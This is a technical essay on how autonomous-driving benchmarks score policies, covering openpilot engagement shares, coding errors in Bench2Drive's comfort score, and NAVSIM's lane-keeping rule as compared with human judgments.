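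The shares of time and distance that openpilot drives can differ widely. Suppose someone drives for half an hour on a highway at 100 km/h with openpilot engaged, then half an hour in a city at 25 km/h without it. Openpilot has driven for 50% of the time but 80% of the distance. If the same person spends 45 minutes on the highway and 15 in the city the next day, the shares rise to 75% and 92%, although the policy is the same.

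A change in the mix of roads can therefore look like an improvement in the software, and so can a change in who uses it. People who buy a device to steer their car are probably keener on automation than most drivers, and those who dislike a new version may stop using the device and drop out of the data. To compare two versions fairly, comma.ai would need to assign them to users at random over the same period.

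Drivers also switch the system off for reasons unrelated to how well it holds the lane. openpilot briefly offered navigation, but comma.ai removed it because it was slowing down other work. A driver who takes over to leave the highway lowers the engaged share even if the lane keeping was perfect. Conversely, a driver may put up with weaving or rough braking because steering on a long journey is tiring. Part of that roughness may come from the controller that carries out the plan. comma.ai scores this controller separately in a public contest.

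In 2026 comma.ai used a similar figure to judge its speed control. Users of the test version of openpilot 0.11 had come to prefer an experimental mode, in which the learned policy controls speed, to the more conventional cruise control. People who install test versions may be more willing than others to try such a mode.

California collects a different kind of field evidence by requiring companies that test automated cars there to report when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), their cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. The takeover reports record problems that an engaged share would not show, but the same policy will look worse with a cautious safety driver who takes over early than with a relaxed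 one.

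## Bench2Drive's comfort score and the cars that stood still

Closed-loop tests expose errors that a comparison with recordings misses, but mistakes in the scoring code can still make the results misleading. Bench2Drive is the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for policies that drive from camera images. It runs each policy on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each with one difficult situation. In October 2026, researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich found that its comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still.

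Bench2Drive's developers had adapted the score from an older benchmark, nuPlan, whose comfort check many other researchers also use.

### The nuPlan comfort check

Motional, a robotaxi company, built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company told its drivers to drive naturally and safely, and left out heavy rain and night driving. In a closed-loop test, a policy takes over from a recorded starting point and drives for up to 15 seconds. The software then checks six quantities against the limits in nuPlan's documentation (nuPlan, 2023).

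| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | between −4.05 and 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² to either side |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³, forward or backward |
| Size of the whole jerk vector | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration (rate of change of yaw rate) | 1.93 rad/s² |

Motional chose these values by examining recorded trajectories of expert drivers. They describe how people drove, not how passengers felt.

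Some of the limits overlap. A car turning at the yaw-rate limit of 0.95 rad/s reaches the lateral acceleration limit of 4.89 m/s² at about 19 km/h. Above that speed, a car in a steady turn exceeds the lateral limit first, so the yaw-rate limit matters only in slow, tight turns.

A single reading over a limit fails the whole drive, and a 15-second drive at ten readings a second involves about 1,000 comparisons. A policy that brakes once at 4.1 m/s² fails even if the rest of its drive is smooth, while one that brakes at 4.0 m/s² at every junction passes.

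Failing costs a policy fairly little. nuPlan's composite score for one drive is

score = M × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort)/16

Each term in the brackets lies between 0 and 1. M is a product of factors that fall, usually to zero, if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives against traffic or makes hardly any progress. Comfort is either 0 or 1, so an uncomfortable drive loses at most 12.5 points out of 100.

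In *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) replayed the human drivers' trajectories in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and 99% passed the comfort check. This is unsurprising, because Motional had fitted the limits to the same kind of driving.

### Smoothing in nuPlan

nuPlan's software smooths the readings with a Savitzky–Golay filter before checking them. The filter fits a quadratic curve to a short run of readings and takes the curve's value or slope in the middle. A run covers 0.8 seconds for acceleration and 1.5 seconds for jerk. If k counts the readings outward from the middle of the run and Δt is the time between them, the jerk is

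j = Σ k aₖ/(Δt Σ k²)

The filter greatly reduces the measured jerk of brief jolts. Suppose a car at a steady speed starts braking at 3.5 m/s² within a tenth of a second. The true jerk is 35 m/s³, more than eight times the limit. The filter spreads the change over 15 readings, for which Σk² is 280, and gives a peak of about 3.5 m/s³, so the car passes. The limit of 4.13 m/s³ is therefore meaningful only with this filter.

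The limits have nevertheless spread beyond nuPlan. NAVSIM's comfort terms use the same kind of thresholds, and the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, lists nuPlan's acceleration and jerk limits in its documentation.

### Half the force of gravity

The lateral limit of 4.89 m/s² is about half the acceleration due to gravity. A car on a bend of 50 m radius reaches it at 56 km/h. In the Delft simulator, participants rated sideways acceleration above 1.87 m/s² "Terrible", so nuPlan's check passes cornering at up to 2.6 times that level. The limit is also above the 3 m/s² that UN Regulation No. 79 allows for lane keeping.

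nuPlan's check does not necessarily pass rides that everyone would find terrible. The Delft labels were too harsh for passengers on the German test track, who could see the road, and nobody in the Delft experiment rated anything close to 4.89 m/s².

The two limits also measure different things. The Delft researchers looked for the acceleration at which a typical person's rating changes from one label to the next. Motional looked for values that ordinary drives rarely exceed, and a limit that 99% of human drives satisfy has to be close to the most extreme values in those drives. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use both kinds of limit to train policies, but in separate profiles. Their "normal" profile uses thresholds from seated passengers, and their "aggressive" profile uses the extremes of observed human driving.

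Smoothing explains little of the gap. A Delft push that peaks at 1.87 m/s² with a jerk of 8 m/s³ lasts about 1.5 seconds, long enough that nuPlan's acceleration filter would preserve more than 95% of its peak.

nuPlan's check can therefore detect driving that is rougher than almost anything in its recordings. Passing it is weak evidence that a ride is comfortable, since a car that takes every bend at 4.5 m/s² also passes.

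### How Bench2Drive changed the check

Bench2Drive's routes take much longer to drive than nuPlan's 15-second scenarios, so almost every policy would exceed some limit at least once. Bench2Drive therefore divides each drive into one-second segments and applies the all-or-nothing rule to each one. A policy's comfort score is the share of segments that pass, averaged over the routes.

Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found several mistakes in the code that does this.

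CARLA reports yaw rate in degrees per second, but Bench2Drive's code compares it with nuPlan's limit of 0.95 radians per second without converting it. One radian is about 57 degrees, so the limit is about 57 times too strict. At 36 km/h, a car fails on any bend with a radius of less than about 600 m, and even gentle curves in city streets are much tighter than that.

The code never calculates yaw acceleration, which is how fast the yaw rate changes. Instead, it smooths the yaw rate and compares the result with the yaw-acceleration limit of 1.93. It therefore checks the yaw rate twice, once against its own limit of 0.95 and once against this looser one. While the degrees error remains, this probably changes few results, because nearly every segment that exceeds 1.93 has already exceeded 0.95. But the yaw-acceleration test doesn't detect a car that jerks its steering back and forth, which it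 was designed to do.

Bench2Drive smooths its data by fitting curves to only seven readings at a time. CARLA records 20 readings a second, so each fit covers about a third of a second, compared with 0.8 and 1.5 seconds in nuPlan. Suppose the acceleration jumps by 1 m/s² between two readings, as easily happens in a simulator that updates its commands in steps. With the correct time between readings, the formula above gives a peak jerk of 4.3 m/s³ for seven readings, which fails, and 1.0 m/s³ for 30 readings (nuPlan's 1.5 seconds at CARLA's rate), which passes easily.

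The code calculates jerk as if CARLA made ten recordings a second. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues say that this doubles the jerk, but their description implies that it halves it, because the code divides the difference between readings 0.05 seconds apart by 0.1 seconds. Either this mistake partly cancels the effect of the short window, or the code does something different from what the paper describes. All eight policies in the study scored higher after the researchers repaired the code, so the errors together had lowered the scores.

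The code smooths each one-second segment of 20 readings on its own. The first three and last three readings in a segment lack neighbours on one side, so the filter smooths nearly a third of the readings badly. This can produce false jolts at the segment boundaries even when the car moves smoothly.

With these mistakes, almost every segment in which the car moves fails. A stationary car has no acceleration, jerk or yaw, so it always passes, and it would still pass if the code were correct. Suppose a car drives for a minute, and the ride is comfortable for half the time and half the distance. The car then either finishes its route or gets stuck for another minute.

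| Scoring method | Finishes after one minute | Gets stuck for another minute |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, every moving second fails | 0% | 50% |
| Repaired code, one-second segments | 50% | 75% |
| Repaired code, scored by distance | 50% | 50% |

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues use the third method. They smooth the whole drive once, over the same lengths of time as nuPlan, and then divide the route into 100 parts of equal length, typically 1 to 2 m each. A part passes if every reading in it passes. They pool the parts from all routes, so that a few easy metres driven before a car gets stuck do not count as much as a whole route. Dividing routes into 10, 20 or 50 parts changed the scores considerably but not the order of the policies they checked.

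### Eight policies and three scores

Eight programs drove all 220 routes. Six drive from sensor data. The other two, CaRL and PDM-Lite, receive the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, and PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules instead of a learned policy. The driving score again combines route completion with penalties. Efficiency is the car's speed as a percentage of the speed of surrounding traffic.

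| Program | Time stationary | Comfort, original | Comfort, repaired code | Comfort, by distance | Efficiency | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 46.0 | 56.8 | 37.2 | 153 | 46.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7% | 39.3 | 79.1 | 72.9 | 135 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 31.7 | 36.8 | 25.9 | 226 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 24.8% | 22.8 | 61.4 | 71.8 | 178 | 81.8 |
| Orion | 23.1% | 14.8 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 152 | 75.3 |
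| PDM-Lite | 20.4% | 22.8 | 32.6 | 35.8 | 251 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 19.8% | 19.6 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 207 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 23.5 | 50.3 | 212 | 87.2 |

The original comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent stationary. For six of the eight programs, the two figures are within 2.4 points of each other, so the score comes close to measuring only how long the car stood still. On one SimLingo route that the researchers plotted, the car earned comfort points only when it was stationary, and even a slight movement lasting about three seconds counted as uncomfortable.

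Fixing the code and the smoothing reduced the correlation with stationary time to 0.66, and scoring by distance reduced it to 0.06. SimLingo dropped from third place to last and VAD from first to fifth, while SparseDriveV2 rose from last to fourth.

With only eight programs, a correlation of 0.06 is very uncertain. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.67 to 0.73. But the argument for scoring by distance doesn't depend on that figure, because a car that stands still covers no distance and so can't earn any further comfortable parts. The researchers treat the low correlation as a sign that the correction works as designed, not as proof that the new score measures comfort better. Proving that would require passengers' ratings, which nobody has collected for these drives.

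Even a corrected comfort score is far from a measure of good driving. UniAD has the lowest driving score of the eight but the second-highest comfort by distance.

Anyone who kept detailed logs can calculate the corrected score without rerunning the simulations. Most published results come without those logs, so readers cannot correct the scores. Some researchers have stopped reporting Bench2Drive's comfort score, but *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), published in November, still uses the official code.

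### Who was steering

Bench2Drive's standard controller also affected the results for UniAD and VAD. It sometimes steered towards the next point on the route instead of following the policy's path, and in some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames. The controller would then help correct a policy's drift out of its lane, which would not happen on a real road, and could replace a swerve round an obstacle with a gentler turn.

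Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this behaviour off and tested both policies on ten routes.

| Program | Driving score, standard controller | Driving score, policy's own steering |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| No camera, constant 18 km/h, steers towards route points | 48.6 | not applicable |

UniAD and VAD had looked equally good, but most of UniAD's score came from the controller. Any measurement of lane position would have had the same flaw, because when the controller helps keep a car near the lane's centre, the car's position is weak evidence of how well the policy drives.

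The benchmark also supplied route points at different distances from the car than in training. UniAD had trained with the next point about 5 m ahead, but in the test that point was typically 65 m away. Moving the points closer raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. The table of eight policies includes both corrections for these two. The researchers did not check whether the other six had also trained with route points spaced differently from the benchmark's.

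### Comfort at matched speed

On the original scores, programs with higher driving scores were less comfortable, with a correlation of −0.73. When comfort is scored by distance, the correlation is −0.42, and differences in speed can account for it. The scores therefore don't show that a policy has to drive roughly to cope with difficult situations.

*SimLingo* (2025) explains that Bench2Drive reports speed separately, as efficiency, because its driving score omits CARLA's penalty for driving too slowly, and slow driving makes it much easier to react to other traffic. Even so, faster programs tended to have higher driving scores (correlation 0.85), partly because programs that stalled or crept along left routes unfinished. Faster programs also tended to be less comfortable (correlation −0.69).

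Those two links alone would produce a correlation between comfort and driving score of about 0.85 × −0.69 = −0.59, even if the two had nothing to do with each other among cars driving at the same speed. The actual figure of −0.42 is less negative than that. To remove the influence of speed, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fitted a straight line to each score against efficiency and compared what was left over. This is equivalent to calculating

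r = (r_cd − r_cs r_ds)/√[(1 − r_cs²)(1 − r_ds²)]

where c is comfort, d is driving score and s is speed. With unrounded correlations, the result is 0.45, so at matched speed the better drivers were, if anything, slightly more comfortable. The original comfort score gives −0.80 by the same method, because a car that gets stuck both stands still and fails to finish its route.

Eight programs are too few to establish how comfort relates to driving skill. If the two were unrelated, a correlation of 0.45 or stronger, in either direction, would still arise by chance about one time in three. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.46 to 0.90, so the true correlation could be moderately negative or strongly positive. The programs are also not a random sample, since the researchers picked them to cover different designs.

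Two pairs of policies are closely matched in speed, and the more comfortable policy has the higher driving score in only one of them. Orion scores 76 on comfort against VAD's 37 and also has the higher driving score. SparseDriveV2 scores 21 points higher than TFv6 on comfort but 7 points lower on driving.

Bench2Drive's efficiency score measures "matched speed" only at 20 checkpoints along the route, so if a car gets stuck between checkpoints, its score may drop very little. UniAD was stationary 46% of the time but still has an efficiency of 135, which would mean it drove 35% faster than the surrounding traffic.

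Part of the link between speed and discomfort may come from scoring by distance. A one-second jolt covers 10 m of road at 36 km/h but only 5 m at 18 km/h. If two cars each have one such jolt at the same junction, the faster car loses twice as many comfortable parts, though passengers might well find the two rides equally rough.

Even if comfort conflicts only with speed, developers still have to choose between them. They can make a car gentler by slowing it down, but its passengers will arrive later and it may hold up traffic. The corrected figures undermine only the claim that a skilled policy must drive roughly.

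### Hard braking in an emergency

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, by much the same group of researchers, suggests another reason why good drivers get low comfort scores. It compares the published scores of 20 methods and again finds a correlation of −0.73 between comfort and driving score. The most comfortable method, TCP-ctrl, scored 51.5 for comfort but 30.5 for driving.

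They first blame the benefit of standing still, but add that the limits may be unsuitable. Motional fitted those limits to ordinary driving, while Bench2Drive's routes are full of situations in which a driver should brake hard or swerve. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car must brake at an average of 4.8 m/s² to avoid hitting them. nuPlan's limit is 4.05 m/s², so the correct response counts as uncomfortable. The "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation No. 157 brakes at up to 7.6 m/s².

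*Shift & Drift*, a Mercedes-Benz study by Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), gives some support to this idea. It converted drone recordings of busy streets in Germany and San Francisco into nuPlan's format and replayed the human drivers' trajectories. The drivers' composite score was about 65 with nuPlan's default limits and about 90 with looser ones, including 6.0 m/s² for braking and 6.0 m/s³ for longitudinal jerk. The researchers considered the human driving safe and kept the looser limits.

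Comfort can explain at most half of that difference, because it is worth only 12.5 points. The rest must come from other limits that the researchers loosened, such as how far a car may stray outside the road and how close it may come to a collision. Some of the excess jerk might not be real. The drone recordings had 12.5 readings a second, and the researchers raised this to 20 by drawing straight lines between readings, which can add sharp corners to a smooth movement.

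The faulty code and the unsuitable limits could both lower comfort scores on Bench2Drive. Unsuitable limits should make cars fail mainly around the emergency and pass on the rest of the route, while faulty code should make them fail wherever they move. The SimLingo route fits the second pattern, since the original code failed even a slight movement. The large rise in UniAD's and Orion's scores after the repair also suggests that the code was the problem.

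Unsuitable limits could still explain some of the remaining failures. PDM-Lite has the best driving score of the eight, but it fails on 64% of its route when comfort is scored by distance. An emergency stop alone is too short to explain this. Braking from 36 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 10 m, and the 1.5-second jerk window could spread the failure over another 7.5 m, for a total of about 12% of a 150 m route. Swerves would add to that distance, but PDM-Lite probably also drives roughly where nothing forces it to.

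A direct test would use the repaired code to score each route separately before and after the hazard appears, and have careful human drivers drive the same routes in a simulator. If the human drivers also failed the comfort check near the hazard, the limits would be too strict for emergencies. If they passed, the policies would be braking later or harder than necessary. Loosening the limits would then allow policies that detect hazards late to pass.

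The matched-speed result is weak evidence that the comfort limits are not the main problem. If handling an emergency well meant exceeding them, the better programs should score lower on comfort at the same speed. The eight programs show no such effect, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include one.

### CaRL and its reward

CaRL was the most comfortable of the eight programs for its speed. On the line that relates comfort to efficiency, a program as fast as CaRL would score about 54 for comfort. CaRL scored 72, which is 17.9 points above the line. Orion came second, at 13.0 points above. The programs typically lie about 16 points from the line, so CaRL's 4.9-point lead over Orion could easily be chance.

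Aghajanzadeh and colleagues find the result notable because, they say, CaRL had no comfort term in its reward. If so, a policy could learn to drive smoothly just by learning to drive well. But the paper that introduced the policy contradicts them. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

rₜ = RCₜ × Πpₜ − T

RCₜ is the share of the route the car completes in one time step, and T is a penalty for a collision or for running a red light. The factors pₜ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward when the car commits a lesser fault, such as speeding. Jaeger and colleagues include comfort among these factors and say that it must stay above zero, because a policy cannot avoid uncomfortable driving early in training and would otherwise get no reward. During training, they also feed the time remaining on a comfort penalty to the part of the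 system that predicts future rewards.

The reward is still unusually simple. Earlier reinforcement-learning policies often had separate rewards for speed, position and heading, and could exploit them. Roach, one such policy, sometimes learned to wait at a green light because it earned a reward for standing still once the light turned red. The route limits how much reward CaRL can earn in total, so it gains nothing by waiting. Bench2Drive's comfort score had a closely related problem, since standing still earned points every second. Researchers solved both problems by counting progress along the route instead of time.

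Other design choices may have made CaRL smoother. It chooses its steering and acceleration from a probability distribution. Jaeger and colleagues restricted the shape of that distribution so that CaRL would not overuse full throttle and full braking, which they associate with discomfort. CaRL also knows exactly where other road users are, whereas a policy that relies on cameras may brake for something it has misjudged. But PDM-Lite has the same advantage and its comfort score was only 7.5 points higher than expected for its speed, so exact information is probably not the whole explanation.

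Canevaro and colleagues used their busy streets to test a version of CaRL trained for nuPlan. It passed the loosened comfort check in 78% of drives, compared with 91% for the human drivers. PlanTF, a policy trained by imitation, passed in 79% of drives but made only 36% of the human drivers' progress along the route, compared with 83% for CaRL.

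## NAVSIM's lane-keeping rule and the human drivers who break it

Bench2Drive's comfort score doesn't measure lane position. NAVSIM, the benchmark built from recorded traffic, has scored both comfort and lane position since its second version. A car fails the lane-keeping check if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people who drove the recorded cars fail this check in 13% of the test scenes. They were trained drivers, and many of them seem to have had good reason to move over.

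### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM takes its scenes from 120 hours of nuPlan's recordings. In each scene, a policy receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight on. It returns a plan for the next four seconds, which a simulated controller then follows. The first version combined five checks on the resulting motion into the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give as

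PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C)/12

C is nuPlan's comfort check. The second version extends that check and adds four others. NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)* gives the new formula, here without a filter that comes up later:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC)/16

| Component | Full marks if the car | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
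| NC, no at-fault collision | causes no collision | 0, ½, 1 |
| DAC, drivable area | keeps all four corners on the road | 0, 1 |
| DDC, driving direction | travels less than 2 m against traffic in any one second | 0, ½, 1 |
| TLC, traffic lights | enters no junction on red | 0, 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | would hit nothing within 0.9 s at its current speed and heading | 0, 1 |
| EP, progress | gets as far as a rule-based planner could safely get | 0 to 1 |
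| LK, lane keeping | is never over 0.5 m off centre for more than 2 s | 0, 1 |
| HC, history comfort | continues smoothly from its recorded motion | 0, 1 |
| EC, extended comfort | plans much the same motion as it did half a second earlier | 0, 1 |

A zero in any of the first four components makes the whole score zero. A lane-keeping fault lowers the score by 2/16, or 0.125, when everything else is perfect. Each scene's lane-keeping score is either 0 or 1, so a lane-keeping figure such as 0.87 is an average over many scenes.

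Papers that report an "EPDMS" do not all use this formula. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) introduced lane keeping and extended comfort in a score of the same name, but with different weights and a stricter lane rule that counted a single moment off centre as a fault. In *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) explain that they had to rewrite these checks for NAVSIM because the original code was not public. They set both weights to 2 because they considered the checks harder to pass than the others but less critical. Kirby (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, also gives lane keeping a weight of 2.

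### Slow lane changes fail

The lane-keeping check measures the distance from the car's centre to the nearest lane centreline. It leaves out junctions, where the centrelines on the map often don't match the painted markings. Cao and colleagues wanted to discourage lingering between two lanes or hesitating partway through a lane change. They allow two seconds off centre so that a decisive lane change can pass.

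On the smooth lane-change curve used earlier, a car spends 41% of the lane change more than half a metre from both lane centres, however long the change takes. That is 1.2 seconds of the three-second lane change, which passes, and 2.5 seconds of the six-second one, which fails. The longest lane change that always passes takes 4.9 seconds.

Both lane changes stay within nuPlan's comfort limits at ordinary speeds, so if the two plans are otherwise equal, the three-second one scores 0.125 higher even though it is much rougher.

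UN Regulation No. 79, by contrast, requires automatic lane changes on this curve to take at least 4.7 seconds. A car would have to finish the lane change in 4.7 to 4.9 seconds to be sure of satisfying both rules.

The result also depends on when the scene begins, because NAVSIM scores only four seconds. If the scene begins at the start of a six-second lane change, the car is half a metre off centre after 1.8 seconds and stays at least that far off for the remaining 2.2 seconds, so it fails. If the scene begins 2.5 seconds into the same lane change, only 1.7 seconds of the offset remain, so the car passes.

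Neither NAVSIM's documentation nor Cao and colleagues list a separate exemption for lane changes. The Autoware Foundation added one when it adapted the score for its own software. Its version ignores offsets while the car is signalling and for one second before and after. It also exempts cars crawling in a queue, which could otherwise fail while standing still 60 cm off centre. NAVSIM could not copy the lane-change exemption directly, because a NAVSIM plan contains positions and headings but no indicator signal.

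The descriptions of the rule also differ on which centreline counts. Cao and colleagues use the closest lane, while *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) refers to the centreline of the route. If the route followed only the car's original lane, even a three-second lane change would fail, since the car would end up 3.5 m from the line. Autoware uses the closest lane within the route. If NAVSIM does the same and its routes include both lanes, the first two descriptions would agree.

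A car can weave and still pass the rule. If it swings 49 cm to each side of the centre, it never exceeds the limit, but its SDLP is 35 cm, compared with about 22 cm for the drivers who had drunk alcohol in the Dutch road tests. A car that swings 80 cm to each side every ten seconds is beyond the limit for 2.9 seconds at a time and can fail. If it makes the same swing every six seconds, it is beyond the limit for only 1.7 seconds at a time and passes, although the ride is rougher.

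### History comfort and extended comfort

A smooth plan can still begin with a jolt, for example if the car is turning left and the plan starts by steering right. History comfort is meant to detect this. The software puts the last 1.5 seconds of the human driver's motion in front of the plan and applies nuPlan's comfort check to the whole sequence. In an example from Cao and colleagues, only yaw acceleration exceeds its limit, and it does so exactly where the policy takes over.

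Extended comfort compares two plans that a policy made half a second apart. For the period that both plans cover, the software calculates the root-mean-square difference in each of four quantities:

d = √[Σ(new valueᵢ − old valueᵢ)²/N]

| Quantity | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.7 m/s² |
| Jerk | 0.5 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | 0.1 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 0.1 rad/s² |

Such a check could catch a policy like Ceresini and colleagues', whose individually smooth plans together produced rough commands. Extended comfort doesn't measure how rough the planned motion is, so it passes two plans that brake equally hard at the same moment. It may also fail a policy that rightly changes its plan because a pedestrian has stepped out.

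Extended comfort separates policies much better than history comfort does. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of published planners, history comfort ranges only from 97.3% to 98.3%, while extended comfort ranges from 53.9% to 87.9%.

Choosing plans that score well on the other components can make successive plans less consistent. Chen and colleagues used a learned scoring model to choose among candidate plans from a planner called DrivoR. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 64 raised the EPDMS on a difficult set of scenes from 40.0 to 54.6, but lowered the share of plans consistent with the previous one from 45% to 40%. When they also calculated each candidate's consistency and included it in the choice, that share rose to 58% and the EPDMS to 56.7.

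Song and colleagues report that the recorded human drivers pass the extended comfort test in only 90% of test scenes. This is odd, because the two "plans" being compared, half a second apart, are overlapping pieces of the same recording and should match. The failures probably come from the simulation, which restarts the controller in each scene and may follow the same path slightly differently. If so, a policy could lose points for the same reason.

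### Why lane keeping stands out

Song and colleagues scored the human drivers' own paths on navtest, NAVSIM's standard test set.

| Component | Human average |
|---|---|
| Collisions, drivable area, direction, time to collision | 1.00 each |
| Traffic lights | 0.97 |
| Progress | 0.87 |
| Lane keeping | 0.87 |
| History comfort | 0.98 |
| Extended comfort | 0.90 |
| EPDMS | 0.90 |

They infer from human drivers' low scores for lane keeping and progress that EPDMS does not match human judgment. NAVSIM's scene selection exaggerates the contrast with their safety scores. Dauner and colleagues filtered out every scene in which the human driver's PDMS was below 80 out of 100, mostly to remove data errors. A driver who fails the time-to-collision check can score at most 7/12, or 58, and one who leaves the drivable area scores zero. This guaranteed perfect human scores on those two components. PDMS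 did not include lane keeping, so scenes in which the driver broke that rule stayed in.

NAVSIM also excludes scenes in which a car could score more than 80 by continuing straight ahead at a constant speed. The remaining scenes have more turns, obstacles and stops than ordinary driving, so the 13% failure rate is a poor estimate of how often people drive off centre on a normal trip.

Some failures result from sensible driving. Song and colleagues describe people who moved over briefly to pass a stopped vehicle or to leave more room at the side. Other failures may come from a habit of driving to one side of the lane. Unlike SDLP, NAVSIM's rule counts a steady offset, so a driver who always stays 55 cm from the centre fails even without weaving.

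In EPDMS, a lane-keeping fault lowers the score by 2/16 and losing a fraction p of the possible progress lowers it by 5p/16, so the two penalties are equal when p = 0.4. Suppose a van has stopped at the edge of the lane. A driver who takes three seconds to pass it, 70 cm off centre, and makes full progress scores 14/16, or 0.875. A plan that stays in the middle of the lane behind the van and makes 65% of the possible progress scores 1 − 5 × 0.35/16 = 0.891, which is higher regardless of how much room there was to pass.

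### DriveCritic's pairs

Song and colleagues compared these trade-offs with human judgment in 1,166 scenes from the test set. For each scene, they paired the human driver's path with an alternative from a large fixed collection, and an annotator chose the better path.

In 663 pairs, lane keeping conflicted with progress. One path, either the human's or the alternative, kept to the lane rule, while the other broke it but scored at least 0.2 higher on progress. In the other 503 pairs, both paths scored perfectly on everything except progress, where the human's score was lower.

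| Pairs | Annotator preferred the human path | EPDMS agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping against progress (663) | 608 (91.7%) | 284 (43%) |
| Progress only (503) | 304 (60.4%) | 199 (40%) |
| All (1,166) | 912 (78.2%) | 483 (41.4%) |

Song and colleagues report only the total for EPDMS, but the split between the two groups can be worked out from how they built the pairs. With everything else equal, EPDMS always scores the path with more progress higher. In the second group, its ranking therefore matches the annotator's exactly when the annotator preferred the alternative, which happened 199 times. The remaining 284 matches are in the first group.

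EPDMS matched the annotator's choice in 41.4% of pairs, while random choice would have matched it in about half. Song and colleagues deliberately looked for scenes in which EPDMS and people were likely to disagree, and they discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, so the figure doesn't measure how often EPDMS would rank two ordinary plans wrongly. But it does show that in situations like these, a higher EPDMS is no evidence of better driving.

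The paper's main author did the labelling. Song and colleagues shuffled the two paths in each pair, but someone who had designed the comparison might still recognise which one a person had driven. They did not check whether a second person would agree, and acknowledge that this could have biased the labels. Waymo's human ratings, by contrast, come from experts who score three possible paths for each scene. In the lane-keeping group, the preference for the human path is so strong that a second annotator would probably also have preferred it overall. The 60% preference in the progress group is less certain.

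Song and colleagues also trained a vision-language model as a judge. Its inputs are three camera images, a map with both paths drawn on it, the car's speed and acceleration, and the two paths' scores for lane keeping and progress. The judge agreed with the annotator on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without special training.

The judge's result is less impressive than the gap to EPDMS suggests, because always choosing the human path would have matched 78.2% of the labels. The judge's input didn't identify the human path, but training may have taught the judge to recognise it, since Song and colleagues labelled the human path as better in every training pair that set lane keeping against progress. A model that recognises human-looking paths could do well on this test without assessing whether it was sensible to move over.

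The judge's choice also changed in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths. Its accuracy was about the same in both orders, so it chose the annotator's preferred path both times in only about 67% of pairs. EPDMS, by contrast, is unaffected by the order of the paths. The comparison also doesn't cover comfort, which Song and colleagues left out because they thought it was hard to judge from pictures.

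### When the human breaks the rule too

NAVSIM's developers knew that good drivers sometimes break their rules. They therefore added a filter to EPDMS that compares each policy with the human driver in the same scene. For each component m:

filtered score = 1 if m(human) = 0, otherwise m(policy)

If the human driver failed lane keeping in a scene, every policy gets full marks for lane keeping there. Cao and colleagues give two examples of human drivers failing other components. In one, a truck hid a traffic light and the recording wrongly labelled it red, so the driver appeared to have run it. In the other, the driver made a tight turn close to a parked car and failed the time-to-collision check, although there was no real danger.

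Song and colleagues' human scores do not include this filter. Their formula leaves it out, and the filter would make the human average for lane keeping 1.00, because it gives human drivers full marks even when they fail. Their total of 0.90 also fits the unfiltered components; with the filter, it would be about 0.95.

The filter would have changed many of the comparisons in DriveCritic. In pairs where the human broke the lane rule, both paths would have received the full lane-keeping score, and the human path would have scored higher overall because it made more progress. The annotator preferred the human path in most of these pairs, so EPDMS would have matched the annotator's choice more often. The filter would not have affected pairs in which only the alternative broke the lane rule, or any of the 503 progress-only pairs.

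The published counts do not separate the two kinds of lane-keeping pair, so the exact improvement from the filter is unknown. Even if EPDMS with the filter had matched the annotator on all 663 lane-keeping pairs, it would have matched on only 862 of all 1,166 pairs (73.9%), so the filter could close much of the gap to the trained judge but not all of it.

The filter is also crude. If the human moved left to give a cyclist room, a policy that drifts right towards the cyclist still gets full marks for lane keeping, although other checks may penalise it for getting too close. The filter never helps a policy that moves over for a good reason when the human didn't.

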